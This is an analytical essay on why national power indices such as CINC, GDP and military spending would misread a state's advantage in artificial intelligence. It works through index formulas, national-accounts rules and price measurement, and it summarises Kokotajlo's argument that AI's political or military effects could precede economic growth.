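# Why national power indices would misread an advantage in artificial intelligence

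## National power as something to be measured

National power is a state's capacity to get its way with other states, even against their will. Scholars of international relations use estimates of it to explain alliances and wars. Governments use them to judge which rivals to worry about and how much to spend on defence. Nobody can observe power directly, so most estimates start from statistics on population, steel, energy, economic output, soldiers and military budgets. Analysts often combine these into one number per country.

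A state might grow much stronger because its artificial intelligence (AI) systems are better than its rivals', while its population, steel output and army stay the same. The usual measures of national power might not reflect the change.

In *Measuring National Power in the Postindustrial Age*, a report for the US Army, Tellis, Bially and colleagues (2000) raised much the same worry about information technology, asking whether it had made the established indices outdated. They were concerned that some aggregate indicators had ranked both the Soviet Union and Iraq as fairly significant powers, but the Soviet Union then collapsed from within and Iraq's forces proved ineffectual in war. They argued that to tell "truly" powerful states from "apparently" powerful ones, analysts would also have to consider things that are harder to count, such as a country's aptitude for innovation and the quality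 of its institutions.

### Resources and outcomes

There are two main ways to measure power: by what a state has, or by what it achieves. (Tellis and colleagues put a third approach between them, which studies the situations and relationships in which states try to influence one another.)

Measuring power by outcomes is closer to the ordinary sense of the word. The political scientist Robert Dahl classically defined A's power over B as the extent to which A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. But an analyst can score a contest only after it ends, and the score covers only the issue that was at stake. A state that prevails over fishing rights may still lose over a border. It is also hard to know what B wanted, and if B would have given way regardless, A's success is no evidence of A's power.

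Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, adds a more basic objection, which he calls the exercise fallacy. He argues that power is a capacity, which can exist without succeeding on a given occasion. The United States did not get its way in Vietnam, yet few people would conclude that it was the less powerful side. He therefore treats power as a probability of prevailing.

Measuring power by resources lets an analyst rank many states on the same observable quantities before any contest begins. Intelligence services and defence ministries need this, and most scholars who build indices take this approach. The difficulty is knowing which resources matter and whether a state can actually use the ones it has. An analyst who forgets this commits what Kitchen calls the vehicle fallacy, which is confusing power with the things that produce it. In his example, a bottle of whiskey can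 make someone drunk, but only if they drink it, and how drunk they get depends on the drinker.

### Indices and proxies

A capability index is a single number that combines several national statistics to stand for a country's power. The largest collection is probably that of Höhn (2011), in *Geopolitics and the Measurement of National Power*, who assembled 69 such formulas. One dates from 1741 and all the others from between 1936 and 2010. The political scientist Michael Beckley calls measures such as gross domestic product (GDP) gross indicators, because they count resources without subtracting the cost of producing, feeding and protecting them. (What remains after the subtraction is a state's net resources.)

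The formulas vary a great deal. The shortest has two variables and the longest 236. The best known, the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), averages a state's share of the world total on six material indicators. Clifford German's index of 1960 has a different structure:

$$G = N(L + P + I + M)$$

In the formula *N*(*L* + *P* + *I* + *M*), *L* is land, *P* population, *I* the industrial base, *M* the size of the military and *N* nuclear capability. Ray Cline's 1975 formula adds up a country's size, economy and armed forces, then multiplies the sum by scores for its strategy and national will. Somebody has to assign those scores by judgement.

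No accepted theory of power settles questions such as whether nuclear capability should multiply the other terms or be added to them. Höhn found that 73% of the formulas use arbitrary weights, 17% take their weights from statistical procedures alone, and 10% rely on surveys of how people perceive power.

The indices tend to agree, but their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Richard Merritt and Dina Zinnes compared five of them in the late 1980s and found an average rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 would mean an identical ordering of countries. Among the weaker half of countries, the figure dropped to 0.46. Höhn considers even the higher number misleading, because differences in population account for most of the agreement. China, for example, will outrank San Marino on nearly any formula. Indices with the same ingredients will also miss the same things. If those ingredients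 don't capture an advantage in AI, five indices that all show two states level are much closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

Most of the ingredients are proxies, easily measured quantities that analysts use in place of ones that are hard to measure. Tellis and colleagues observe that people who rely on a single variable, such as military spending or national income, have mostly picked it for convenience or because the data were available. This is fine as long as everyone remembers that the number is a proxy. In *Back to Bipolarity*, Lind (2024) compares great powers on GDP, military spending and similar metrics, and takes care to call them "proxies for power—not definitions of power".

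Proxies for power can mislead for mundane reasons. Kitchen points out that military spending rises with cost overruns, veterans' pensions and corrupt procurement, none of which adds to what an army can do. He also cites Nigeria, where GDP rose by 89% in 2014 because statisticians revised the base of the national accounts. Any formula that relied on GDP would have rated Nigeria far more powerful from one day to the next.

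### The two links

A statistic is informative about national power only if it reflects the resource it stands for and that resource contributes to the ability to prevail. Kitchen doubts that a single total of national power makes sense, but still asks analysts to explain both links for any metric they use. Nigeria's revision broke the first link because it changed the figure without any change in the economy. The second link failed for Iraq, whose large army could not win.

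The second link is weak in general, at least for the customary measures. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) tested how well the capability ratio, the standard measure of how two states compare in military power, predicts the outcomes of militarized disputes, and found that it did barely better than random guessing. They then used machine learning to build a new score from the same underlying data, and that score did better by an order of magnitude. So the raw statistics contain information about who prevails, but the usual way of combining them loses much of it.

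Lind instead starts from a list of great powers between 1820 and 1990 on which historians and political scientists largely agree, and tests which metrics separate those countries from the rest. GDP does, but GDP per person does not, since many rich countries were never great powers.

Both tests are useful, but they rely on past cases. A model that learns from past disputes, or a metric that reproduces a list of past great powers, is only reliable to the extent that the past is representative. No state on Lind's list owed its rank to AI, so a metric could pass her test perfectly and still fail to capture an advantage in AI.

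### What counts as an AI advantage

An AI advantage is the power a state gains because the AI systems it can use are more capable, more numerous or better applied than a rival's. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state's influence historically depended on wealth and population, but that once AI can automate work, power will depend on how capable the systems are and how many chips there are to run them. They also expect successful adoption to be a determining factor in national strength.

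It is worth keeping the three apart, because they leave different traces in the statistics.

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) compares AI models to combat aircraft, which specialists sort into generations. An air force with mostly fifth-generation aircraft should do well against a larger fleet of second-generation ones, so a count of aircraft would mislead. By analogy, a state with a somewhat better model may be able to do things that a rival cannot do with any number of worse ones. It is uncertain how far the analogy holds, because the gap between two AI models may be much smaller than three generations of aircraft.

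After training a model once, a developer can run as many copies as its compute allows. Compute is the processing capacity of the chips used to train and run AI systems, and analysts often express it as a number of standard chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, for example, converts every chip into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, based on how many operations per second each can theoretically perform.

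Epoch AI, a research institute, has also worked out how copies and capability interact. Let *T* be the compute spent on training a model and *I* the compute spent on running it. Twice the running compute means twice as many copies and so twice the output. More training compute makes each copy more productive. With some simplifying assumptions, output is then proportional to

$$I \times T^{c}$$

where *c* is somewhere around 1, though Epoch AI stresses that the value is quite uncertain. If *c* is exactly 1, a state that doubles both kinds of compute gets four times the output. The relation holds only within limits, because at some point extra training stops making up for a shortage of running compute. Within those limits, a state with twice its rival's chips could have considerably more than twice its rival's AI output.

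In October 2025 Epoch AI made a rough estimate of how many human workers the running copies of OpenAI's models would equal. OpenAI's main model was then GPT-5, and Epoch AI put the company's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of text that language models process). A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through perhaps 240,000 tokens in a working day, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million people. But a GPT-5 token may accomplish less than a human one. A second method, based on how many tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks that take people a known time, gave between 2.4 million and 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two methods into a median of 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that the model could already do.

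That interval is enormous, and the figure is more than a year old. Even so, the median is over three times the workforce of the world's largest employer, and none of these workers would appear in a census. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes a more extreme version, in which powerful AI is a "country of geniuses in a data center", and regards it as a grave national security matter.

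A state could gain an advantage over another with the same models and number of chips by reorganising its firms, ministries and armed forces around the technology. Some researchers have begun to account for this in measures of population. *Beyond headcount and human capital* (2026) proposes an "Effective Cognitive Population", which adjusts a country's headcount for the productivity of its people, its AI opportunities and the quality of the governance that turns those opportunities into capacity.

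### Four ways an index can go wrong

An index built from the traditional statistics might not register an AI advantage at the right time or at the right size. Suppose two rival states are equal in population, steel, energy, GDP, troops and military spending, and one of them acquires a model that can find flaws in the other's military software faster than the other can repair them. An index might make four errors in measuring that advantage.

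1. It can miss the advantage. None of the six statistics has moved, so the index still shows two equal states.

2. It can record the advantage late. Perhaps the leading state's firms take up the same technology over the next decade and its GDP pulls ahead. The index is then right in the end, but it is of no help to anyone who had to make a decision in the meantime.

3. It can record the advantage at the wrong size. Data centres use electricity, so an index that counts energy will go up when a state builds them. It will go up by the same amount whether the models inside are excellent or mediocre. A rival with less efficient chips could even score higher, because it burns more electricity to do the same work.

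4. It can record something that is not power. Money spent on data centres that stand idle, or on military systems that no unit ever learns to use, still adds to the totals.

An index that does not move may still be correct, though, because an AI advantage is by definition a kind of power, and a lead in model quality might not amount to one. Suppose a company has the best model in the world and has not released it. If the government could call on that model at short notice, with enough chips to run it and people who know how to use it, the state has a capacity it has not yet exercised, and the index should reflect it. If the government could do none of this, the index is right not to change. Two analysts could agree on every fact about the model and still disagree about which case applies, because they disagree about how the resource translates into the ability to prevail, and better statistics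 on the resource would not settle that.

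## The Composite Index of National Capability and its six parts

Most quantitative research on war measures power with CINC. *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online textbook on conflict research, reports about 1,200 Google Scholar results for "CINC score" between 2000 and 2025, and says it is hard to find a conflict study that doesn't use the index. CINC has only six parts, and its makers publish their data and coding rules, so we can work out fairly exactly how an AI advantage would affect it.

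### Origins and formula

J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey introduced the index in 1972, in a study of capabilities and major-power war between 1820 and 1965. The index belongs to the Correlates of War Project, a long-running academic effort to collect data on wars and the states that fight them. The first data set covered only the major powers. Singer later extended it to all states in the international system, and the series now starts in 1816.

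The six components come in pairs. Total population and urban population stand for demographic strength, iron and steel production and primary energy consumption for industrial strength, and military personnel and military expenditure for military strength. For each component, an analyst divides the state's figure by the world total to get a share, and then takes the mean of the six shares:

$$\text{CINC}_i = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}\frac{x_{ik}}{X_k}$$

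Here $x_{ik}$ is state *i*'s amount of component *k* in a given year, and $X_k$ is the total for all states. The score runs from 0 to 1 (0 to 100 per cent). If a figure is missing, the mean covers only the remaining components.

Each component is a share of the world total, so a state gains only when it grows faster than the rest of the world. Because the shares are added up, strength in one component can offset weakness in any other. A state with no army and no military budget could in principle score 67%.

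The index weights its six parts equally, so one per cent of the world's people counts as much as one per cent of its steel production. In 2022, this meant that about 80 million people counted as much as roughly 19 million tonnes of steel. That ratio is unlikely to reflect how much people and steel each contribute to national capability, but nobody has a theory that gives a better one. The weights also favour populous countries more than they seem to, because city dwellers count in both total population and urban population.

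The index also treats all units of a component as equal. In the codebook for version 5.0, *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation*, Greig and Enterline (2017) admit that this is a "sometimes questionable assumption". A soldier who directs twenty autonomous drones adds as much to the score as a soldier with a rifle.

Why these six? The codebook's main answer is comparability. The project wanted indicators that meant something in every year since 1816, and meant roughly the same thing throughout, for a very wide variety of states. That is a sensible rule for someone who wants to compare the Crimean War with the Gulf War. It also shuts out any technology that did not exist in 1816, however important it later becomes, unless the technology happens to move one of the older statistics. (The project has bent the rule at least once, when it switched from iron production to steel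 production, so the list of ingredients is not sacred.)

Greig and Enterline distinguish material capabilities from power. They explain that the project meant to capture the scholarly consensus on the main components of capability, not to build the best predictor of success in diplomacy, crisis or war, and they mention "mounting evidence" that the two differ. So if CINC does not reflect an AI advantage, some of the blame lies with people who use it for a purpose it was not designed for.

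### The age of the newest scores

The Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* describes the current edition, which covers 1816 to 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so the newest CINC scores describe the world before large language models were in wide use. The military personnel figures are older still, because the coding rules use troop counts as of 1 January.

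Delays like this are normal for the series. The codebook for version 5.0 is dated February 2017, and its data end in 2012. Version 6.0 came out in 2021 with data to 2016. If the pattern holds, scores for 2026 will appear in 2030 or 2031. Many readers wait longer because they get the figures second-hand. Our World in Data's *Military personnel as a share of total population* (2024), a chart page on a widely used statistics site, still drew on version 6.0 in May 2026, so its line ended ten years earlier, in 2016.

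A few years' delay in the data matters a great deal for AI, though little for steel or population, which change slowly. AI developers release new leading models every few months, so a lead could open and close several times between two editions.

Still, the delay is the easiest of the index's problems to fix, because a government could apply the formula to current statistics in a few minutes. The remaining question is whether an advantage in artificial intelligence would change those statistics.

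### What an AI lead does to each component

The table gives shares for two illustrative states. A looks a little like the United States, with a small share of the world's people and a very large military budget. B looks a little like China.

| Component | A's share (%) | B's share (%) | Effect of an AI lead on the leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total population | 4 | 18 | None |
| Urban population | 5 | 21 | None |
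| Iron and steel production | 4 | 54 | Almost none |
| Primary energy consumption | 16 | 26 | Up with more data centres, down with more efficient chips |
| Military personnel | 6 | 10 | None, or down if machines replace soldiers |
| Military expenditure | 38 | 13 | Up if the armed forces pay for the AI |
| **CINC** | **12.2** | **23.7** | |

B scores nearly twice as high as A. The gap is 11.5 points, and steel alone accounts for 8.3 of them.

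Suppose now that A acquires much better AI than B.

**Total population** stays the same. This component counts people regardless of what they can do, so 100,000 of the world's best AI engineers moving to A would raise its CINC by only about 0.0002 points. Counting AI systems as people would add little too. Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI in October 2025 was 7 million digital workers, and adding them to A's population would raise its score by about 0.015 points.

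**Urban population** does not change with an advantage in AI either, but the figures can jump when the definition changes. Until 2001 the series counted people in cities of at least 100,000, and from 2002 it counts people in urban agglomerations of at least 300,000. Greig and Enterline warn that this switch may have changed the values significantly between 2001 and 2002. A new definition could easily shift this component more than the arrival of a transformative technology would.

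**Iron and steel production** might rise slightly, since data centres and power stations contain steel. But the component credits steel to the country that produces it, and B produces over half of the world's supply. If A imports steel from B to build its data centres, B's score will rise.

**Primary energy consumption** is the component that an AI lead is most likely to raise. Suppose A builds enough data centres to increase its total energy use by a tenth. Its share of the world total goes from 16% to 17.3%, and its CINC rises by 0.22 points. This reflects the AI lead only crudely, because energy use doesn't measure how good the models are. And if A's companies rent data centres in a third country, that country's score goes up instead.

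A's score can also fall when its technology improves. If data centres made up a twentieth of A's energy use and new chips halved the energy they needed, A would lose about 0.06 points. In practice, A would probably use the spare electricity to run more chips, in which case its score would stay level while its AI output doubled.

**Military personnel** can only stay the same or fall. The project counts troops who are under the national government's command, intended for use against foreign adversaries and ready for combat. This excludes reserves, most paramilitary forces, software, and the civilian engineers at an AI company, however much the armed forces rely on them. If A's autonomous systems let it halve its army with no loss of fighting strength, its share of the world's soldiers drops from 6% to 3.1% and its CINC drops by nearly half a point.

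**Military expenditure** rises if A's armed forces buy the AI themselves, and does not if private companies develop it with their own money.

Together, these effects can lower a state's score even as it becomes stronger. Suppose A raises its energy use by a tenth and halves its army, but spends the savings on machines, so its military budget doesn't change. A is now stronger, perhaps much stronger, but its score falls from 12.2 to 11.9, and the gap between the two states widens from 11.5 points to 11.7.

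Halving an army is drastic, and it may be a long time before any state does it. If A keeps all its soldiers, its score rises, but by so little that an analyst could mistake the change for noise.

### Energy and industry as inputs to AI

Defenders of the index can reasonably reply that AI needs electricity, and a country that cannot generate enough of it cannot run many chips, however good its engineers are. AI also needs data centres, power lines, turbines and cooling equipment, which countries with heavy industry can build faster. If AI ends up running robots and drones, somebody will have to manufacture them in large numbers. On this view, B's 26% of world energy use and 54% of world steel are potential AI assets, and the index is right to give B credit for them.

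This is a good argument about potential. Greig and Enterline say the components are meant to reflect the resources a nation "could bring to bear" in a militarized dispute, and the argument fits that purpose. In a contest that lasted decades, B might well turn its industrial base into a larger stock of chips than A could ever power.

Total energy use is weaker evidence of who is ahead in AI now, because it mostly reflects heating, transport and factories. An analyst can learn very little from it about how many AI chips a country has, since a country could use a quarter of the world's energy without owning any.

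The arithmetic makes things worse. Each extra percentage point of world energy use adds only a sixth of a point, or 0.17, to a state's CINC. How much energy would A need to draw level with B through this component alone? Let *s* be A's new share, and let the shares of all other states shrink in proportion. A's other five shares add up to 57 and B's to 116, so the scores are equal when

$$57 + s = 116 + 26 \times \frac{100 - s}{84}$$

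This gives *s* ≈ 69, so A would have to account for about 69% of the world's energy use. If everyone else's consumption stayed constant, A's would have to multiply by about 11.5 and the world's by about 2.7. No plausible programme of data centres would increase consumption that much. Long before A reached that share, its AI would probably have settled which state was stronger, one way or the other.

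The codebook offers grounds for another defence. Greig and Enterline agree that political institutions, competent citizens and skilled national security elites matter, but they leave them out because they see them as affecting how efficiently a state uses its capabilities, not as capabilities themselves. One could put AI in the same category. A model that helps A's officers plan better would then be like a good staff college, which CINC has never counted.

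The comparison works for a model that only makes existing staff a little better at their jobs. It works less well for chips and data centres, which are physical, countable and expensive, like blast furnaces, or for AI that does work no staff could do. Even someone who accepts the defence has to concede that CINC then measures only one of two factors that are multiplied together, and leaves the reader to judge the other.

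### The index's record on earlier rivalries

CINC already accounts poorly for technology. Lind observes that it measures a country's scale but not its sophistication, and that it has therefore given dubious readings of the balance of power since the information age began. It shows the Soviet Union overtaking the United States in the 1970s, just as Soviet failure to keep up with the technological frontier was hastening the country's decline. It puts China near parity with the United States in the 1980s, and for 2007 it ranks India third in the world, far ahead of France, Germany and the United Kingdom.

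CINC ranked the Soviet Union ahead of the United States, even though Soviet GDP peaked at about 44% of American GDP by Lind's figures.

China took first place in the index in the late 1990s. By 2007 its score was 19.9%, against 14.2% for the United States and 7.3% for India. Few people at the time thought China was already that much stronger than the United States.

Accounts differ on when the crossings happened. Some date China's lead to 1996 and others to 1999. Shaw, in *The Topography of Geopolitics*, has China reaching parity only in 2004 and the Soviet Union moving ahead in the late 1960s. The most likely reason is that writers used different editions of the data. The project rebuilt the whole energy series for version 3.0, for example, and later changed the definition of urban population. Such revisions are small for most purposes, but they can move a crossing by years when two scores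 converge slowly. If a gap closes by 0.3 points a year, a revision of one point shifts the date by more than three years. Writers may also differ on whether to date China's lead from the first year it was ahead or from the year after which it never fell behind.

Version 3.01 made a large change to Russia's score by correcting a single entry out of about 72,000. The entry gave Russia's military personnel in 2000 as 15,200 thousand, when the figure should have been 1,004 thousand. The correction lowered Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05. A mean of six shares is very sensitive to one extreme value, whether that value is a typing error or B's 54% of the world's steel.

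The Soviet and Chinese readings count against CINC because they conflict with expert opinion, although in the Soviet case that opinion benefits from hindsight. The Soviet Union was also a formidable rival. Lind points out that it sustained a global competition for decades despite its much smaller economy, so its steel output and large army did add something to its power. But in both cases CINC overrated a large industrial state relative to a technologically stronger one, which is the kind of error that matters for AI.

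*The Balance of Power and War* compares many measures of power, finds them all strongly correlated, and concludes that the choice between them is unlikely to make a massive difference for most research. That is probably right for a study that covers every pair of countries since 1816. But the choice can matter when the question is which of the top two states is ahead, because two indices can agree almost perfectly across 190 countries and still rank the top two differently.

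### Whether better weights would help

Perhaps the components are fine and the trouble lies in the plain average. Carroll and Kenkel provide the best evidence for this.

The capability ratio is one state's CINC score divided by the sum of both states' scores. For A against B, it is 12.2 / (12.2 + 23.7), or about 0.34. Research has found this ratio to be a poor guide to the outcomes of disputes.

Carroll and Kenkel built their better score by training an ensemble, a machine-learning method that combines the predictions of several models, on the outcomes of past disputes. They gave it each component as a separate input instead of averaging the components. The resulting Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score estimates how likely each side is to win if the two states fight. It predicts much better than the capability ratio, but the improvement may still be modest in absolute terms because the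 ratio is such a weak predictor.

The new score also changed some results of earlier studies. Carroll and Kenkel reran 18 studies that had used the standard measure as a control, and substituting their own score usually improved the statistical fit, including on data not used to fit the models. In a further replication, the original conclusion no longer held. With DOE scores, conflict was always most likely when the state that benefited least from the existing arrangements had a preponderance of power.

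Re-weighting the index's six components can change which state ranks higher, but it doesn't make the index measure AI. A beats B on military expenditure and loses on the other five components. If those five share the remaining weight equally, A ranks higher once military expenditure has a weight of about 43%. An analyst who believes that A's AI makes it the stronger state might be tempted to choose such a weight, but A would still rank higher if it lost all its models and its military budget stayed the same.

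Any formula based only on the six statistics will give two states with identical statistics the same score. If the states differ only in the quality of their AI, changing the weights or using machine learning to derive the formula will not separate them.

A flexible statistical model can get round this at least partly, because states with different AI will rarely have exactly the same statistics. A has 38% of the world's military spending and 6% of its soldiers, so it spends about five times as much per soldier as B does, which suggests that A's forces are technologically advanced. If such states have tended to win in the past, a model trained on past disputes can learn to favour them, which a plain average can't do. But this indirect evidence would be weak or absent if A's advantage came from a company that developed its AI without military money. The model can also learn how much spending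 per soldier matters only from disputes in which AI played little or no part.

The obvious alternative is to add a seventh component. Suppose it is compute, and that A has 70% of the world total and B has 15%. With equal weights of one-seventh each, A's score rises to 20.4 and B's falls to 22.4, so B is still ahead. If the weight on compute rises from 14% to a little over 17%, A overtakes B. The ranking of the two strongest states now depends on a difference of three percentage points in one weight. Carroll and Kenkel's method cannot estimate that weight, because there are no past disputes between states with large stocks of AI chips to estimate it from.

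## What GDP and military spending record of AI

GDP seems more likely than CINC to register an AI advantage. It covers almost everything an economy produces for sale, so some of a large AI industry's output would almost certainly enter the total. It also passed Lind's test of distinguishing great powers from other states. Military spending, which analysts often use alongside GDP, relates directly to armed strength. But both are sums of money, and a powerful AI system can be cheap to use or belong to a company that no defence ministry pays.

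### AI in the national accounts

Statisticians can calculate GDP by adding up what final buyers spend:

$$\text{GDP} = C + I + G + (X - M)$$

GDP equals *C* + *I* + *G* + *X* − *M*, where *C* is household consumption, *I* investment, *G* government purchases, *X* exports and *M* imports. GDP subtracts imports because the other terms include goods made abroad. It counts only final purchases. A baker's flour is an intermediate input, so GDP includes its value once, in the price of the bread.

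Three economists at the Bank of Italy, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, followed AI through these terms.

GDP counts chips as investment but subtracts imports. Suppose an American company buys $1 million of servers that a Mexican factory assembled from Taiwanese chips. Investment and imports both rise by $1 million, so US GDP doesn't change, even though the country now has the chips. If an American factory had made them, GDP would have risen by $1 million. This happened on a large scale in early 2025, when imports offset much of the investment. US investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 104% in the first quarter, but imports of computers and peripherals grew by 236%. Carpinelli and colleagues found that subtracting technology imports cut the contribution of technology investment to growth that quarter from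 over one percentage point to about 0.3. Over the first nine months of the year, the net contribution was roughly a fifth of all growth.

The economist Jason Furman's widely quoted figure is that information processing equipment and software made up 92% of the increase in US demand in the first half of 2025. This does not contradict the Bank of Italy figure, because Furman's measures what Americans bought rather than what America produced. Purchases are the better measure of how much AI capacity the country was acquiring, but GDP measures production.

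Sales of AI services add to GDP quickly when the buyer is a final user. A personal chatbot subscription counts as consumption, a foreign firm's rental of an American data centre as exports, and a defence ministry's spending on a commercial cloud to run its models as government purchases. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of 72 advanced chips costs about $4.5 million to install and rents for between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year, with running costs of around $0.2 million. They conclude that sales from new data centres could soon add about as much to GDP as building them did. That depends on the racks staying busy, rental prices holding up, and most of the output going to final users. They had no data on the last condition, but assumed it was met because few ordinary firms had yet adopted AI.

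Free services have no price, so GDP does not count them. If someone stops paying a translator and uses a free chatbot instead, measured consumption falls. GDP also leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download for free. A government could run half its ministries on one, and the national accounts would record little beyond the spending on chips and electricity.

AI that a firm uses in its own business is an intermediate input. Suppose a carmaker pays an AI company $10 million, lays off staff who cost it $30 million, and makes the same number of cars at the same price. The AI company's value added rises by $10 million, and the carmaker's falls by $10 million because it now buys more from other firms. GDP is unchanged, and it rises only if the carmaker builds more cars or its former staff produce something elsewhere.

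If a developer never sells a model but books the training run as research and development, statisticians count the run as investment. Because there is no sale price, they generally value it at what it cost. A $1 billion run that produces the best model in the world therefore adds the same amount to GDP as a $1 billion run that produces nothing useful. If the developer then uses the good model privately, to design chips or find software flaws, that work adds nothing to GDP until it leads to something the developer sells or books as a further investment. GDP is also a gross figure, so it doesn't subtract the wear on the developer's chips.

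### What the 2025 rules change

Most countries compile their national accounts under a common standard, the System of National Accounts (SNA), last revised in 2025. The revision improves how the accounts cover the digital economy in two ways.

Under the old rules for measuring GDP, a database that a firm bought could count as an asset, but data it had gathered for its own use did not. *Reclassifying Own-Account Data as a Capital Asset*, from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, explains that the revision recommends treating both as capital. A draft handbook from the UN Statistics Division limits this to digital data that is produced by recording observations and yields an economic benefit in production. The data an AI company collects to train its models could qualify.

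Counting data as an asset has a small effect on measured growth. BEA's experimental estimates, in *Toward Economics Statistics On: Own-Account Data and Databases Assets for 1997–2024*, add 0.07 percentage points a year to US growth between 2002 and 2024, which makes the measured economy about 1.5% larger by the end. The change has a larger effect on estimates of what drives growth. *The Impact of Capitalizing Data on Productivity Growth in the U.S.* finds that it raises the contribution of information technology capital to GDP growth by about a third.

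The second change lists AI as an "of which" item under computer software, according to Strassner's International Monetary Fund slides, *AI data and the update of the system of national accounts*. Countries can use this item to separate AI from other software when they find that useful. If the major powers all did so, analysts could compare how much each invests in AI software, which is very hard today because the accounts combine it with other software. The figures would still measure investment, not the quality of the models.

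### Price and volume

AI tends to make things cheaper, which is a problem for any measure based on spending. Suppose a security review of a computer program costs $1,000, and AI cuts the price to $10. If customers then order 20 times as many reviews, they spend $200 for every $1,000 they spent before. Spending has fallen by 80%, while the amount of work done has risen twentyfold.

To measure real growth, statisticians divide spending by a price index. If AI cuts the price of a review by 99% and spending on reviews falls from $1,000 to $200, an index that records the price drop would value the $200 at $20,000 in old prices, so real output would be 20 times higher. But if statisticians treat the AI review as a new product with no earlier price to compare it with, the index may miss the price drop, and real output would appear to fall by 80%.

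The answer for the whole economy depends on further choices. If the economy also produces $9,000 of other things, at unchanged prices and quantities, total spending falls from $10,000 to $9,200.

| How statisticians treat the price of a review | Recorded real growth |
|---|---|
| They miss the price fall | −8% |
| They value every review at the new price of $10 | +2% |
| They value every review at the old price of $1,000 | +190% |
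| They average the old-price and new-price results, in one jump | +72% |
| They do the same, but link many small steps as the price falls steadily | +17% |

All five rows describe the same economy doing the same work. The United States averages the results from old and new prices and links successive periods, so its figure would probably be close to the last row if the price of reviews fell gradually. Growth is much lower in that row because reviews shrink from 10% of spending to about 2% as they get cheaper, so each further increase in their number adds less to measured growth.

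Comparing states in current dollars makes the problem worse because current dollars are not adjusted for falling domestic prices. Suppose a rival still pays $1,000 per security review and buys one for every 20 the leader buys. The rival's measured GDP is $10,000, while the leader's is $9,200. In practice, the leader's customers would spend the $800 they saved on something else, which would make the totals equal. The leader would still have no lead in GDP despite doing 20 times as many reviews.

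The choice of price data has already affected headline growth. On 25 November 2026, BEA raised its estimate of US growth in the third quarter from 3.4% to 4.3%. IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026) reports that software accounted for much of the increase in investment, and that BEA attributed this mainly to revised producer prices. Part of the extra growth therefore came from a new estimate of software prices. Price data matter a great deal when prices in general are rising fast. In its second estimate for the second quarter of 2026, BEA (2026) estimated that GDP grew by 8.0% in current dollars but only 1.5% in real terms, with price changes making up the difference. It has since raised the real figure to 2.2%.

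### Late gains and bottlenecks

Even with a perfect price index, GDP would record only the effect AI had already had on output, and that effect may take years to appear. Carpinelli and colleagues observe that AI appears in the national accounts first as spending. Productivity rises later, once firms have redesigned their work around AI.

Electricity followed this pattern: factory owners at first used it only to replace the central engine that had driven all their machines. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper by four researchers at OpenAI, suggests that the use of AI may have lagged its potential in much the same way. It also allows for the opposite explanation, that the models were not yet good enough.

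Reorganising a company is a kind of investment, but GDP mostly doesn't count it as one. Channels TV's *AI boom drives intangible investment to record level* (2026) reports the World Intellectual Property Organization's (WIPO) view that AI's lasting effect comes mainly from software, data, research and changes in how companies work. WIPO's figures show that investment in "organisational capital" grew by 4.9% a year between 2013 and 2023. National accounts record software as an asset but most spending on reorganisation as a running cost. A firm partway through reorganising around AI can therefore look less productive than one that has not started.

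Bottlenecks also hold back the gains. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the work in some process *k* times faster, and the rest takes as long as before. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1 - s) + s/k}$$

If a shipyard spends half its time on design and AI makes design 100 times faster, the shipyard finishes ships only about twice as fast. If AI can do 99% of the work of finding software flaws, the same speedup makes the search about 50 times faster. Most of an economy is more like the shipyard, but some activities that matter a great deal to states, such as code-breaking and hacking, are more like the search for flaws. An AI lead could therefore change what a state can do to its rivals well before it changes GDP much.

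### Kokotajlo's argument

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected to using world economic growth to judge how far AI had come. He wanted to know when humanity would pass a "point of no return", after which people could do little to reduce the risks from AI. He was not writing about rivalry between states, but his reasoning also applies to a state that gains a decisive lead.

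Faster growth would be an effect of AI capabilities and would arrive some time after them. A point of no return would also be an effect of AI capabilities, perhaps different ones, and would have its own delay. The two sets of capabilities may not appear together, and the delays may not be equal, so anyone who expects growth and the point of no return to coincide has to explain why.

Kokotajlo argues that economic growth could come after AI's political or military effects. New AI abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. A model that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace office workers, but might be well worth the money as an adviser to a political faction. A political or military takeover can also be quicker than transforming an economy, which requires designing products, building factories and displacing established firms. Finally, superpowers in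 a cold war might hoard their best AI, so that technology capable of speeding up growth would exist but not be for sale. This last scenario is the closest to a national advantage that GDP fails to reflect.

European expansion is a historical example of power shifting before economic growth accelerated. Cortés took two years to conquer Mexico, and by 1700 European powers dominated the world's oceans and ruled most of the Americas. World output was still on roughly the path it had followed since antiquity, and growth did not pick up much until around 1850.

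The history is suggestive, but I would not put much weight on it, and Kokotajlo himself warns against relying heavily on such analogies.

Much of Cortés's success came from smallpox and local allies, and AI has no obvious equivalent of either. World output is also the wrong measure of an advantage that belongs to a few countries. In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, one reader argued that country figures were more robust and that growth was already picking up by 1700. Kokotajlo agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better measure, but thought that most of his points still held. He says explicitly that growth could accelerate years before the point of no return, and never claimed that it must come afterward.

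### The reply, and the US figures

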